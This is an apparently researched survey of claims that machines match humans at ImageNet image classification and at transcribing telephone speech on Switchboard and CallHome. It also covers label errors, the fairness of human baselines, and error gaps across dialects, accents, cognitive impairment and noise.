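People made most of their errors on animals, especially dogs. On the 590 object categories, even A, the weakest of the five people overall, beat FixRes by 2 points on the original set and by 7.6 on V2. All five people got the same ten photographs wrong, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 models got the same 27 photographs wrong, and 19 of those showed objects, including a cup and a nail. An overall score therefore depends heavily on how many dogs are in the test.

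All five participants co-wrote the study, so they were not typical test-takers. A, B and C had also seen every test photograph and its labels months before. Memory probably didn't decide the result, since D and E had seen none of the photographs and E came first. The participants also settled the answer key, so where a category is vague, their answers would tend to agree with their own reading of it. This should matter least on objects, where few people would dispute the labels and the human lead was largest.

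### The 2026 relabelling

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) at the Czech Technical University in Prague have since relabelled all 50,000 validation photographs. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* presents the result, released in August as ReImageNet. Seven people trained by the group worked through the categories in related groups, drew a box around each object that stood out and gave it every label that applied. Software suggested boxes and labels, but the annotators could ignore them.

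They found that about 12% of the official labels were wrong. Of the photographs, 33.3% had more than one valid label and 3.8% showed nothing on the list of 1,000 categories. The published counts imply that the 12% includes the 3.8%. In the remaining 8% or so, the photograph showed something on the list, but not what the label named.

In 2014, Russakovsky and colleagues estimated that 0.3% of labels were wrong. They used different photographs and checked only those that Karpathy or GoogLeNet got wrong with five guesses. If someone guesses several similar snakes and one matches an incorrect label, the answer counts as correct and nobody checks the label. Their estimate was therefore probably far too low.

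The 33.3% figure is less reliable than the 12% figure. Earlier relabelling projects had found several valid labels on between 11.0% and 21.6% of photographs. Volkov and colleagues attribute their higher figure to their original plan of labelling everything visible. They dropped that plan when annotators started zooming in on objects a few dozen pixels wide and the labels came to depend on how closely each person looked. An answer key with more valid labels also accepts more answers as correct, so scores from different relabellings are not comparable.

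The new labels changed some scores much more than others. EVA-02, a network trained on ImageNet's own labels, went from 91.33% to 91.38% on the photographs with at least one valid label. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose OpenAI model released earlier in 2026, went from 72.5% to 77.6%. On photographs with one valid label, where that label replaced a wrong one, GPT-5.4 was right 46% of the time and EVA-02 was right 36% of the time.

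EVA-02's total stayed steady even though many of its results on individual images changed. In an earlier stage of the same project, *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) relabelled 625 of the categories and reported how often each model was right under both the old and new labels. Their figures imply that, where the annotators had replaced the official label with a different one, EVA-02 gave the old label about 61% of the time. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, did so about 38% of the time. Some of these answers will be confusions between things that look alike. But a network trained on ImageNet's labels also learns their mistakes and odd conventions, and scoring against the original labels counts those mistakes as correct. People don't have this advantage, which is a reason to distrust any close comparison between people and ImageNet-trained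 systems on the original labels.

A general-purpose model's score depends on how the question is asked. On one sample of 625 photographs, GPT-4o picked the official label 99.6% of the time when the three other options were random, 90.7% when they were easily confused with the official label, and 74.7% when it had to choose from all 1,000 categories. GPT-5.4's score of 77.6% is therefore a poor guide to how well the model sees, and it can't fairly be compared with a human score from a different version of the task.

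The annotators also made mistakes. Kisel and colleagues rechecked the photographs on which their team had rejected the official label and GPT-4o disagreed with the team. Annotators saw the competing answers in random order, without knowing their source. They accepted GPT-4o's answer, either alone or alongside the team's, in 52.6% of the cases with one label and 49.5% of those with several. In those cases, careful, trained people had missed or mislabelled something. These photographs were among the hardest in the collection, so the result doesn't mean that GPT-4o was as good as the annotators in general.

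Volkov and colleagues then looked for label errors in the test sets that others had derived from ImageNet. They took photographs on which GPT-5.4 and another strong model, SigLIP 2, gave the same answer, and counted how often the label contradicted it. The rate was 4.7% on ImageNet with its new labels and 11.2% on V2. On ObjectNet it was 9.0%, compared with 5.3% for the matching ImageNet categories. If the models are equally reliable on ImageNet and V2, the excess on V2 amounts to at least 436 wrong labels in 10,000.

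Wrong labels in V2 could account for part of the drop that Recht and colleagues measured, but it's hard to say how much from these figures. They compare V2's single labels with ImageNet's corrected ones, so we can't conclude from them that V2's labels are worse than the original labels used to score the systems in 2019, 12% of which were wrong. Two models will also agree on a wrong answer more often if the photographs are harder, which would inflate the count. Some of the drop is certainly real, because the systems still lost 5 to 8 points when Shankar and colleagues scored both sets with labels they had checked themselves, while the people lost almost nothing.

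### Models against trained people since 2020

Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) made the most direct later comparison in *When does dough become a bagel?*, reusing E's answers. They reviewed every apparent mistake by a large Google model on the relabelled validation photographs. Of the 676 mistakes, 298 were correct answers, unclear cases or errors in the answer key. One was a tray of raw dough that the model had called a bagel. The correction raised the model's accuracy from 96.3% to 97.9%.

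They then compared two models with E on the same 1,000 original photographs. The better model, Greedy Soups, scored 98.6% and E scored 97.4%, or 14 errors to E's 26. The model led on animals and other living things, 98.4% to 95.4%, while E led on objects, 99.0% to 98.8%, a difference of about one photograph. The review probably favoured the models a little, because the panel rechecked all the models' errors, while E's answers had been reviewed only in 2020. Even so, a model had now done at least as well as the best of the five people.

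Greedy Soups made different kinds of mistakes than people did. Vasudevan and colleagues judged that about 36% of its remaining errors would look obviously wrong to a person who knew the categories, as the Google model's had when it mistook dough for a jigsaw puzzle. They collected 68 photographs on which at least three of four strong models had made such errors. The best of the newer models they tried got 42 right.

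On the original photographs, the 2015 claim was false at the time but had probably become true by 2022, at least for the five people tested so far. The models' lead comes from animals, and on everyday objects the best models and the best person are level. On V2, the last comparison with people was in 2020, and people clearly won. Models have improved a great deal on V2 since then, but their published scores mostly use the original single labels. When Vasudevan and colleagues checked 100 of the Google model's apparent V2 errors, 47 were correct answers or problems with the label, so the published scores can't show whether models have caught up with people.

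Nobody appears to have tested trained people against the 2026 labels either. The 1,000 original photographs that Shankar and colleagues' five people labelled are all among the 50,000 in ReImageNet, so someone could make a first attempt without a new experiment by scoring their old answers, and those of any current model, against the new labels.

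## Human parity in transcribing telephone conversations

Speech researchers had a standard test long before ImageNet. Switchboard is a collection of recorded telephone calls between strangers discussing an assigned topic, such as sports or politics. Texas Instruments made the first recordings in 1990 and 1991 with money from DARPA, an American defence research agency, according to the abstract of a talk by Zweig and colleagues (2017), *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*. CallHome is a similar collection of calls between friends and relatives, who talk more casually and about whatever they like. In 2000, the US standards agency NIST built a test set from 20 conversations of each kind. In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) counted about 21,400 words in the Switchboard portion and 21,600 in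 the CallHome portion.

Early programs did very badly on this kind of speech. *Human parity in conversational speech recognition* (2016), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, quotes a 1995 paper that put the word error rate on Switchboard at about 50%, down from about 70%. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015) reports word error rates of 19.3% for a Cambridge University system in 2000 and 8.0% for IBM's system in 2015.

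The same IBM paper puts the human error rate at around 4%. Researchers had repeated that figure for years, but it came from a 1997 article that cited only a "personal communication" for it, and nobody could say who had transcribed what.

### Microsoft's measurement

Microsoft decided to measure human error on the NIST test set directly. In a paper with the same title as the talk, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) explain that the company already sent dozens of hours of audio at a time to a commercial transcription vendor. One week, they added the NIST recordings without comment. As usual, one transcriber typed out each recording from scratch, and a second listened and corrected the text. The transcripts had a WER of 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome, compared with 5.8% and 11.0% for Microsoft's system.

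This was a sensible way to measure how well professionals ordinarily do, since the vendor had no reason to take special care. The professionals and the machine also received the same audio, cut into short stretches of speech from one side of the call. Before scoring, the researchers tidied the human transcripts so that differences in style would not count as errors. Stolcke and Droppo (2017), in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, later wrote that they had done this partly by trial and error, which amounted to "cheating" in favour of the people.

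Microsoft announced in October 2016 that its technology "recognizes the words in a conversation as well as a person does". The system's error rate was still 5.9%, and the 5.8% figure appeared in a revised paper the following February. In the announcement, Microsoft acknowledged remaining problems with background noise and voices of different ages and accents, and error rates vary a good deal between dialects. In the comments on Language Log, the linguist Geoffrey Pullum wrote that in the 1980s he had expected this level of speech recognition to take forty or fifty years, and that he would have bet against seeing it.

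The machine led by only 0.1 percentage points on Switchboard, or about 21 of 21,400 words, and by 0.3 points on CallHome, or about 65 words. If every word were an independent test item, each Switchboard score would have a standard error of about 0.16 points, and the gap between the scores would have a standard error of about 0.23 points, more than twice the gap itself. This estimate is rough because words from the same call are not independent, but Stolcke and Droppo also found no significant difference using two of NIST's standard significance tests and a third that compared error counts utterance by utterance. Microsoft therefore had good evidence that its system was about as accurate as this vendor's routine work, but not that it was better.

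### IBM's slower transcribers

IBM was competing for the same record, and its researchers thought 5.9% looked high compared with the traditional 4%. Saon and colleagues therefore arranged a second measurement with Appen, a transcription company. Appen chose three transcribers for the quality of their past work and taught them the conventions of the reference transcripts. Each worked independently, listened to the audio three or four times, and took 12 to 14 hours to transcribe each hour of it. A fourth, senior transcriber then checked all three versions, listening to the audio once or twice more.

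| WER (%) | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's vendor, after correction | 5.9 | 11.3 |
| IBM transcriber 1, before / after checking | 6.1 / 5.6 | 8.7 / 7.8 |
| IBM transcriber 2, before / after checking | 5.3 / 5.1 | 6.9 / 6.8 |
| IBM transcriber 3, before / after checking | 5.7 / 5.2 | 8.0 / 7.6 |
| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8 | 11.0 |
| IBM's system, March 2017 | 5.5 | 10.3 |

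IBM took transcriber 2's checked scores, 5.1% and 6.8%, as the human baseline. By that standard, neither company had reached parity. Saon and colleagues thought parity was attainable on Switchboard but called it "a distant dream" on CallHome. In its press release, IBM (2017) said that finding a standard measure of human parity was "more complex than it seems".

Stolcke and Droppo pointed out that IBM had picked its best transcriber using scores from the test itself. The objection is fair, since the best of several scores is partly luck, but it makes little difference here. The three transcribers' average error rate after checking was 5.3% on Switchboard and 7.4% on CallHome. Transcriber 2 was also the most accurate on both sets, before and after checking, which looks more like skill than luck.

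On Switchboard, whether the systems reached human parity depends on which transcriber they are compared with. Microsoft's system beat transcriber 1's unchecked work, and IBM's beat the checked version. If Appen had supplied only that transcriber, IBM could have announced parity too. The choice makes no difference on CallHome, where even the worst of the six transcripts, with an error rate of 8.7%, had far fewer errors than either system.

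### Why the CallHome figures differ so much

The two human baselines for CallHome differ by 4.5 percentage points, or nearly 1,000 words. Saon and colleagues attribute the difference to omissions. Microsoft's vendor omitted 6.5% of the words in the reference transcript, which is close to the total error rate of 6.8% for IBM's best transcriber. The vendor omitted "I" 73 times and "and" 59 times, while IBM's best transcriber omitted them 20 and 18 times.

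Part of the reason may be that the people IBM hired could hear the whole conversation, as Stolcke and Droppo learned from the IBM researchers. A listener who knows what two relatives are talking about and is used to how they speak can often make out a word that would be lost in an isolated fragment. Microsoft's vendor had only the fragments. Microsoft's system also had no context from one utterance to the next, which made the comparison even, but Stolcke and Droppo acknowledged that the lack of context took away an advantage people normally have.

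Xiong and colleagues had suggested two other explanations for the omissions. Transcribers may prefer to leave out a word they aren't sure of, and professionals have to work quickly. IBM changed the context, time, training and selection of transcribers all at once, so its results can't show how much each contributed. Context didn't prevent every error. When one CallHome family mentioned someone called Bentsy, IBM's best transcriber wrote "Benji" ten times.

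There is therefore no single human error rate on these recordings, even for professionals. Stolcke and Droppo reported that the Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes the recordings, found that very careful transcribers disagreed with each other on 4.1–4.5% of words in a similar test set, and quick transcribers on 9.6%. IBM could have lowered its baseline further by hiring more people or letting them discuss their disagreements, and Stolcke and Droppo asked where one should "draw the line on human effort". Karpathy made a similar point about ImageNet when he described human accuracy as a curve.

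Microsoft's researchers narrowed their claim when they published it in a journal. *Toward Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, by Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, accurately describes the 2016 baseline in its abstract as one for "commercial bulk transcription". Judged against transcribers who took more time and heard the whole call, the original claim was premature on Switchboard and wrong by a wide margin on CallHome.

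### Microsoft reaches 5.1%

In August 2017, Microsoft accepted IBM's figure for Switchboard and announced that a new system had matched it. *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2017) describes a combination of seven systems with a WER of 5.1%. One addition was a language model that used everything both speakers had said so far to estimate which words were likely to come next. This gave the system some of the context that Microsoft's vendor had lacked, but in a test of that one component, it lowered the WER only from 6.8% to 6.7%.

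The final step to 5.1% came from studying the 2016 system's mistakes. Its most common error was to write "uh-huh" where a speaker had said "uh". The two sound alike, but speakers use "uh" to show that they want to go on and "uh-huh" to invite the other person to continue. The system had made this mistake 29 times on Switchboard, and the human transcribers only 4 times. The researchers added a penalty for writing too many words like "uh-huh", and the error rate fell from 5.2% to 5.1%. On the separate development recordings, it stayed at 7.2%.

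They set the size of the penalty using the development recordings, so they did not tune on the test set, as Baidu may have done through its repeated submissions. But the idea came from errors on the same conversations they then used to measure the improvement. A difference of a tenth of a point can also easily disappear in rounding. It would be more accurate to say that the system matched IBM's best transcriber to within a few dozen words. Xiong and colleagues left CallHome, where machines had been furthest behind, for future work.

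### Familiar voices

Saon and colleagues also pointed out that 36 of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard test appear in the standard training data, some in as many as eight other conversations. The test calls themselves were new, but a system trained on someone's other calls may have learned how that person pronounces things. Saon and colleagues thought this overlap was the biggest problem with the test and that it helped explain why machines did so much worse on CallHome.

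Stolcke and Droppo checked this by looking separately at the four speakers who were not in their system's training data. The system's average error rate was 7.5% on those four and 5.9% on the other 36. The human transcribers had not trained on any of the voices, yet their rates showed almost the same gap, at 7.7% and 6.0%. Stolcke and Droppo concluded that the four speakers happened to be harder to understand.

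It was a clever check, and it does explain the raw difference. With only four speakers, however, it can't rule out a benefit large enough to matter. Stolcke and Droppo report that error rates varied between speakers with a standard deviation of 2.8 points for the machine and 3.4 for people, and that the two rates had a correlation of 0.65. The difference between machine and human error on a given speaker therefore has a standard deviation of about

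$$\sqrt{2.8^2 + 3.4^2 - 2 \times 0.65 \times 2.8 \times 3.4} \approx 2.65$$

points. Averaged over four speakers, it has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The machine could have gained a point or two from familiar voices and the figures could still have come out as they did. The companies were arguing over differences of less than one point.

Other test sets give a better idea of how much the choice of recordings matters. *On the limit of English conversational speech recognition* (Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury, 2021) describes a later IBM system with an error rate of 4.3% on Switchboard, well below the human 5.1%. Its error rate on CallHome was 6.8%, the same as that of IBM's best transcriber, so the distant dream of human parity there had taken about four years. The paper cautions that most of the Switchboard speakers were in the training data, that the researchers had adjusted some of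 the system's settings on this test set, and that the human error rate might have been overestimated.

Tüske and colleagues also tested the system on three collections of calls that NIST had used in 2002, 2003 and 2004, for which IBM also had human scores. People made fewer errors on all three. Their error rate was slightly lower on the 2002 set (6.0% against the system's 6.3%) and the 2004 set (4.7% against 5.2%). The gap was larger on the 2003 set, where people had an error rate of 4.5% and the system had 7.2% on one part and 5.9% on the other. Researchers had used these sets much less than the 2000 one, and the results suggest that the system's lead on Switchboard was partly due to that particular test.

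### Similar totals, different mistakes

Two transcripts with the same WER can contain very different mistakes. A commenter on Language Log argued in 2016 that human errors usually preserve the gist of a sentence, whereas machine errors are often bizarre and can make it unintelligible. If so, a machine transcript could be less useful than a human one with the same WER.

Stolcke and Droppo tried an informal version of the Turing test, in which a judge has to tell a machine from a person. At a speech-processing conference in 2017, they showed visitors the correct text of an utterance next to the human and machine transcripts, and asked which transcript was the human one. They used only utterances in which the two transcripts differed and at least one had an error. The visitors were right in 188 of 353 trials, or 53%. Someone guessing at random would do at least that well about 12% of the time.

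The experimenters had even told the visitors about the "uh" and "uh-huh" confusion, so the machine's errors can't have looked very strange. The visitors' real success rate could still have been as high as about 58%. They also saw only one utterance at a time and couldn't hear it, because the audio playback didn't work. They were judging which transcript looked human, and someone reading both transcripts of a whole call might find one more useful than the other.

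Stolcke and Droppo also found that people and the machine made the most errors on the same short words, such as "I", "it" and "and". In 2021, Mansfield, Ng and colleagues pointed out in *Revisiting Parity of Human vs. Machine Conversational Speech Transcription* that these are among the most common words in English, so they would top almost any list of errors. The researchers used Microsoft's human and machine transcripts to compare the errors on each type of word with how often that type occurred.

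The machine left out 31% fewer words than people did on Switchboard and 49% fewer on CallHome. But on CallHome it was 80% more likely to misrecognise a content word, such as a noun or a main verb, and about three times as likely to insert one that nobody had said. In one error, it turned "jazzercise" into "jazz exercise". When people added a word, it was more often an "a" or a "the" that made the sentence more grammatical.

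The largest differences were in what Mansfield and colleagues call conversational words, which include "um", "uh-huh" and phrases that manage the flow of talk. People missed 8% of these on Switchboard and more than 13% on CallHome. The machine missed 65% fewer of them than people did, but misrecognised 81% more. A missing "um" hardly matters to someone reading a transcript, and leaving it out may even be an improvement. But a program that holds a conversation needs these words to know when to speak. Mansfield and colleagues therefore suggest that a machine may have to transcribe better than people to converse as well as they do.

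The breakdown of errors that Xiong and colleagues published in 2016 shows how much the claim of parity depended on counting omissions. The breakdown comes from a version of their system with slightly higher error totals.

| Share of reference words (%) | Machine, Switchboard | People, Switchboard | Machine, CallHome | People, CallHome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substituted | 3.3 | 2.6 | 6.5 | 4.1 |
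| Deleted | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 6.5 |
| Inserted | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.7 |

Excluding deletions, the machine's error rate on CallHome was 7.9% and the human rate was 4.8%. On Switchboard, the rates were 4.0% and 3.3%. By this measure, people made fewer errors on both sets, even though the human baseline was the vendor's hurried work. The measure isn't fair on its own, because a transcriber could score well by writing down only the easy words.

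Mansfield and colleagues couldn't reproduce Microsoft's error rates exactly, because the company had not published its rules for cleaning up the transcripts. Under their own rules, which count "I'm" as one word, people had an error rate of 7.0% on Switchboard and the machine 6.9%. On CallHome the rates were 14.0% and 12.9%. Two of the three significance tests again found no difference, but the one that compared errors by utterance now favoured the machine. These were the same transcripts that Stolcke and Droppo tested in 2017, so choices about spelling and contractions were enough to change that test's result.

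### A corrected answer key

The same Language Log commenter asked who had made the perfect transcript used to score everyone, if professionals get 5.9% of words wrong. Nobody had made one, and the Switchboard reference transcripts contained errors of their own. Faria and colleagues had a linguist correct them in 2022, and the errors were far larger than the margins Microsoft and IBM had argued about.

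IBM researchers gave them the output of the system that Tüske and colleagues had described. With the files that come with the test, its error rate was 4.63%, slightly worse than the published 4.3%. Newer lists of equivalent spellings lowered this to 4.39%, and the corrected references lowered it to 2.72%. Most of the remaining changes concerned contractions and sounds such as "um" and "uh-huh", which some systems leave out by design. The final figure was 2.30%, so the scoring changes had removed half of the apparent errors without any change to the system.

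Faria and colleagues scored four commercial human services in the same way. The best two had WERs of 4.33% and 4.84%. The other two had WERs of 11.7% and 13.0%, mainly because their transcripts omitted many words. But those two services didn't label the speakers, and the scoring may have mishandled overlapping speech. Precision, which doesn't count omissions, was between 97.2% and 97.5% for all four services. IBM's system was ahead even on this measure, at 98.1%. The best commercial speech recognition product, from Microsoft, had a WER of 4.50%, between those of the two better human services, but its precision was only 96.4%.

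The test comes with a segmentation, a file that marks where each utterance begins and ends, and IBM's system received audio already divided up this way, which it wouldn't in ordinary use. The human services and the Microsoft product, which scored 4.50%, worked from whole calls. Faria and colleagues ran five other systems with and without the segmentation, and it lowered their error rates by between almost nothing and 1.3 points. If it helped IBM's system as much as it helped the system that benefited most, IBM's would have scored about 3.6% without it, still better than the best human service. The new answer key didn't obviously favour machines either, since the linguist who corrected it could consult the four human transcripts but none of the machine ones.

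These human services are closer to Microsoft's vendor than to the transcribers IBM hired in 2017, whose work Faria and colleagues did not rescore. The corrections took about 2 points off the published error rate of IBM's system. If they took the same amount off the best transcriber's 5.1%, the result would be around 3%. The machine's lead over careful people would then be less than a point, which the supplied segmentation or the familiar voices could explain. By 2021, a research system could transcribe these Switchboard calls more accurately than ordinary paid professionals, which Microsoft had not shown in 2016. It is still uncertain whether the system could also beat people who listen to each call several times, and such people were ahead on the 2002, 2003 and 2004 calls.

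## Speech recognition across dialects, accents and noise

Microsoft and IBM had argued over tenths of a percentage point on Switchboard calls from 40 speakers. Researchers found much larger differences when they compared groups of speakers. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) tested commercial services from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They used 2,141 snippets from each group, 19.8 hours in all, matched for length and the speakers' age and gender.

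The average word error rate (WER) was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's service was the most accurate, at 27% and 15%, and Apple's was the least accurate, at 45% and 23%. Black men had the highest error rate, 41%, compared with 30% for Black women and about 20% for both white men and white women. The difference was larger among the worst transcripts. If a transcript with a WER above 50% is useless, the services failed on 23% of the snippets from Black speakers and 1.6% of those from white speakers.

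These figures compare groups of speakers and don't measure how machines compare with people, because the study treated the human transcripts as correct and nobody transcribed the interviews a second time to measure human error. The closest thing to a human measure comes from Koenecke and colleagues' data cleaning. The original transcribers had marked something as unintelligible in 16% of the snippets from Black speakers and 11% of those from white speakers. People may therefore have found the Black speakers' snippets somewhat harder too, although the transcripts came from two separate projects, whose transcribers may have differed in how readily they marked a word as unintelligible.

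### Dialect, grammar and recording quality

Many of the Black speakers used African American English, a variety with its own regular pronunciation and grammar. In speech recognition systems of that period, the gap could have come from the acoustic model, which linked sounds to words, or from the language model, which estimated which words were likely to follow one another.

Koenecke and colleagues found little sign that missing words were a problem, since each service's vocabulary included at least 98% of the words that either group used. They couldn't inspect the companies' language models, so they tested three public ones, including OpenAI's GPT-2, and measured *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of reasonable next words at each point, based on the model's predictions. GPT-2's average perplexity was 45 for the Black speakers and 55 for the white speakers, so the Black speakers' words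 were, if anything, easier to predict.

The researchers then looked for phrases of five to eight words that a Black and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age had both said, such as "and then a lot of the". On 206 such phrases, the five services had an average WER of about 19% for Black speakers and 10% for white speakers. The ratio was about the same as in the full interviews, but the gap in percentage points was smaller because both groups had lower error rates. Since the words were identical, the researchers attributed the gap to the acoustic models, whose training data probably included too little Black speech.

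Recordings of identical words can still differ greatly. All the white speakers lived in California and all the Black speakers in the eastern United States, and the interviews from Princeville, North Carolina, were on cassette tapes from 2004. *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance* (2024), by Li, Cohen and Pakhomov, attributes the disparities to recording quality as well as dialect. Princeville had both the highest median error rate, 38%, and the most features of African American English per word, so it is hard to separate the effects of tape and dialect there. But interviewers in both Washington and Rochester, New York, used digital equipment in 2016, and the median was still 31% in Washington and 20% in Rochester, where the dialect features were about half as frequent. Rochester's figure was close to the 18% and 15% at the two Californian sites. Old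 tapes are therefore unlikely to explain most of the gap.

Grammar also matters more than the average perplexity suggests. Speakers of African American English can leave out "is" or "are", as in "he a pastor". GPT-2's perplexity for that phrase was 305, compared with 67 for "he's a pastor". The average doesn't reflect this difference, probably in part because the Black speakers used fewer different words, which made the rest of their speech easier to predict.

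*Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) compared the effect of the missing verb with that of a pronunciation feature, the loss of a final consonant in words such as "test", in 10,036 utterances from 223 speakers. Across five systems, the missing verb raised an utterance's WER more than the lost consonant did. The lost consonant mainly harmed recognition of the word it belonged to, and its effect on the whole utterance's WER was statistically significant in only one system. When both occurred together, their effects roughly added up.

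This is consistent with the acoustic explanation, because a missing verb can do more damage each time it occurs while pronunciation still causes more of the errors overall. In a sample that a linguist coded for Koenecke and colleagues, the average snippet contained 3.5 features of pronunciation and only 0.5 of grammar. Still, adding more recordings of Black speakers may not be enough if the system also learns from text in which the verb is nearly always present.

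### How an average hides a group

Suppose a system has a WER of 4% on 90% of the speakers in a test and 20% on the other 10%. If everyone says the same number of words, its average WER is 5.6%. A human transcriber with a WER of 6% on both groups would have a worse average than the system but make less than a third as many errors on the smaller group. If the next version of the system has a WER of 3% on the larger group and 22% on the smaller one, the average falls to 4.9%, and the developer can truthfully announce an improvement even though the system now makes more errors on the group that already had the higher WER.

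The most widely used ranking of speech recognition systems, the Open ASR (automatic speech recognition) Leaderboard run by the AI company Hugging Face, relies on such averages. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) gives results for 86 systems as of 27 March 2026. The best average WER was 5.42% on English clips of up to 30 seconds and 7.32% on longer recordings. By November, the top average was about 4.4%, according to *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026). The paper reports that the leading system's error rate was around 2% on test sets of people reading aloud and 5–12% on spontaneous speech.

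The headline figure therefore depends on how many audiobooks and meetings the organisers include. The average for longer recordings includes interviews with African American speakers, but also TED talks and companies' earnings calls. None of these scores is comparable with the human error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard, because the recordings are different and the leaderboard deletes words such as "um" before scoring.

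To make the differences easier to see, the organisers added 11 private test sets in May 2026, as well as separate averages for scripted and conversational speech and for American and other accents (*Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard*, 2026). Keeping the recordings private makes it harder for developers to tune their systems to them. For the same reason, Hugging Face doesn't publish a score for each set, so a user in India still can't look up how well a system handles Indian English. The default ranking leaves out the private sets, partly because the companies that supplied them sell training data to developers.

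### Whether newer systems have closed the gaps

In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether these gaps had shrunk as speech recognition systems improved. They tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025, including Mozilla's DeepSpeech, several versions of OpenAI's Whisper, Google's Chirp 3 and Meta's Omnilingual. They used eight datasets of English with different regional and foreign accents, none of which the systems' developers had used in their published evaluations. For each dataset, they compared a standard accent, either mainstream American or southern British, with the accent that had the highest average error rate.

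The systems often transcribed the mainstream American speakers almost perfectly. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, between Irish and southern British speakers, to 26 points, between Vietnamese and American speakers reading from *The Little Prince*. It narrowed significantly over time on only two of the eight datasets. On one of these, the system that did best with Vietnamese speakers still had a gap of 10 points. On the other, which covers accents of Britain and Ireland, the gap widened again with the latest releases. For Omnilingual, released in November 2025, it had returned to the average for the whole period.

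Metzger and colleagues also found that when a later system was worse than an earlier one, the loss was usually larger for the minority accent. In the most extreme case, Meta's MMS had a WER 65 points higher than an earlier version of Whisper on sentences read by speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language. Developers may not notice such losses, because only 12 of the 61 tests they reported for these systems took any account of varied accents.

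The evidence against steady progress is weaker than it may look. With 16 systems, a correlation between release date and gap has to be stronger than about −0.5 to reach significance, so the test could easily miss a slow narrowing. The systems also have different aims. MMS and Omnilingual cover more than a thousand languages each, and someone who wanted the best English transcript would not have switched to them from Whisper. The researchers picked the accent with the highest error rate in each dataset, so their gaps describe the worst-served group, which was sometimes very small. One collection has 102 non-native speakers from 21 language backgrounds, about five per background. In the only dataset of unscripted speech, the American comparison was a single recording by one of the researchers. None of the datasets covers African American English, although Mojarad and Tang found a similar pattern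 there. Larger or better-trained versions of a system made fewer errors overall, but the effects of the missing verb and the lost consonant did not consistently shrink.

Results for strong accents are similar. Al-Ali, Marew and colleagues (2026) built a dataset called *CARB* from short spoken answers by people from 54 countries, and asked three English tutors to rate each speaker's accent. Across eight recent systems, error rates were roughly twice as high for speakers with heavy accents as for native speakers. The tutors also judged 402 recordings from two speakers. Whisper, the best system on this measure, made errors in about 40% of the accented answers that the tutors found acceptable. This suggests the tutors understood much of what Whisper missed, but they had to list mispronounced words, so they probably knew what each speaker was meant to say, and Whisper was not given that information.

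Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment*, used two versions of Whisper to transcribe 83 older adults reading commands to Amazon's Alexa voice assistant. Adjusted for age and other differences, the word error rate (WER) was 14 points higher for people with dementia than for people with normal cognition. This gap was smaller with the larger model. The study found no such gap between people with mild cognitive impairment and those with normal cognition. The results don't show how the largest models would perform, because both versions were small enough to run on a laptop, which matters for the privacy of medical data.

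Error rates alone are also a poor measure of the harm errors do. Harrington and colleagues examined five minutes of conversation from each of 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester, with regional English accents and mostly Punjabi family backgrounds. They used CrisperWhisper, a variant of Whisper with an average WER of 6.67% on the leaderboard in March. About 10% of the transcript was wrong, despite good microphones, a quiet room and lenient counting ("some of us" for "summer's" counted as one error instead of the usual three). Of the substitutions, 88.5% changed the meaning. About a quarter also made sense and sounded like the original, such as "I didn't look at that" for "I did look at that", so a person checking the transcript could easily miss them.

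Such errors can affect judgments about people. Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025) used software to rate how well tutors talked with their students. Black tutors scored higher than white tutors when the software used human transcripts, but this advantage was no longer evident with machine transcripts, which were less accurate for Black tutors. Training the speech recogniser further on Black speech reduced the bias but did not remove it.

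### People and machines in noise

People used to be clearly better than machines at understanding speech in noise. *Too Good to Be True* (De Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann, 2026) tested both on the same recordings. Twenty listeners transcribed short passages of read English in three forms: clean, with noise added, and with the noise then filtered out by one of five neural networks. At the worst setting, the noise was slightly louder than the voice. The listeners could pause and replay each passage. The table gives the word error rates, with the range across the five filters in the last column.

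| WER (%) | Clean | Noisy | Noisy, then filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.9 | 14.4 | 18.8–31.0 |
| QuartzNet, an older system | 5.4 | 41.8 | 27.3–40.3 |
| wav2vec2, an older system | 3.9 | 29.8 | 18.9–31.5 |
| Whisper Base, a small model | 2.6 | 14.6 | 17.0–35.6 |
| Whisper Large v3 Turbo | 1.9 | 5.9 | 8.6–22.1 |
| Parakeet TDT v2 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 10.2–26.6 |

On clean speech, wav2vec2 had a slightly lower error rate than the listeners, but in noise it made about twice as many errors. Anyone who had tested it only on clean recordings could have claimed that it matched human listeners, which would have been badly wrong for noisy speech. Parakeet and the large Whisper model, both trained on far more varied audio, beat the listeners in every condition. In noise, Parakeet made about a third as many errors as the listeners.

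De Oliveira and colleagues write that Whisper outperformed people in all settings, but their figures show the small versions slightly behind in a few. Whisper also occasionally repeats a phrase many times, which can push the WER for one recording far above 100%. The researchers counted any such failure as 100%, so the averages understate how bad these failures can be.

Filtering out the noise made speech recognition worse for people and for the strongest systems, though it helped the two older ones. The filters remove some of the speech along with the noise and add distortions that were probably missing from the training data, even for systems trained on noisy recordings.

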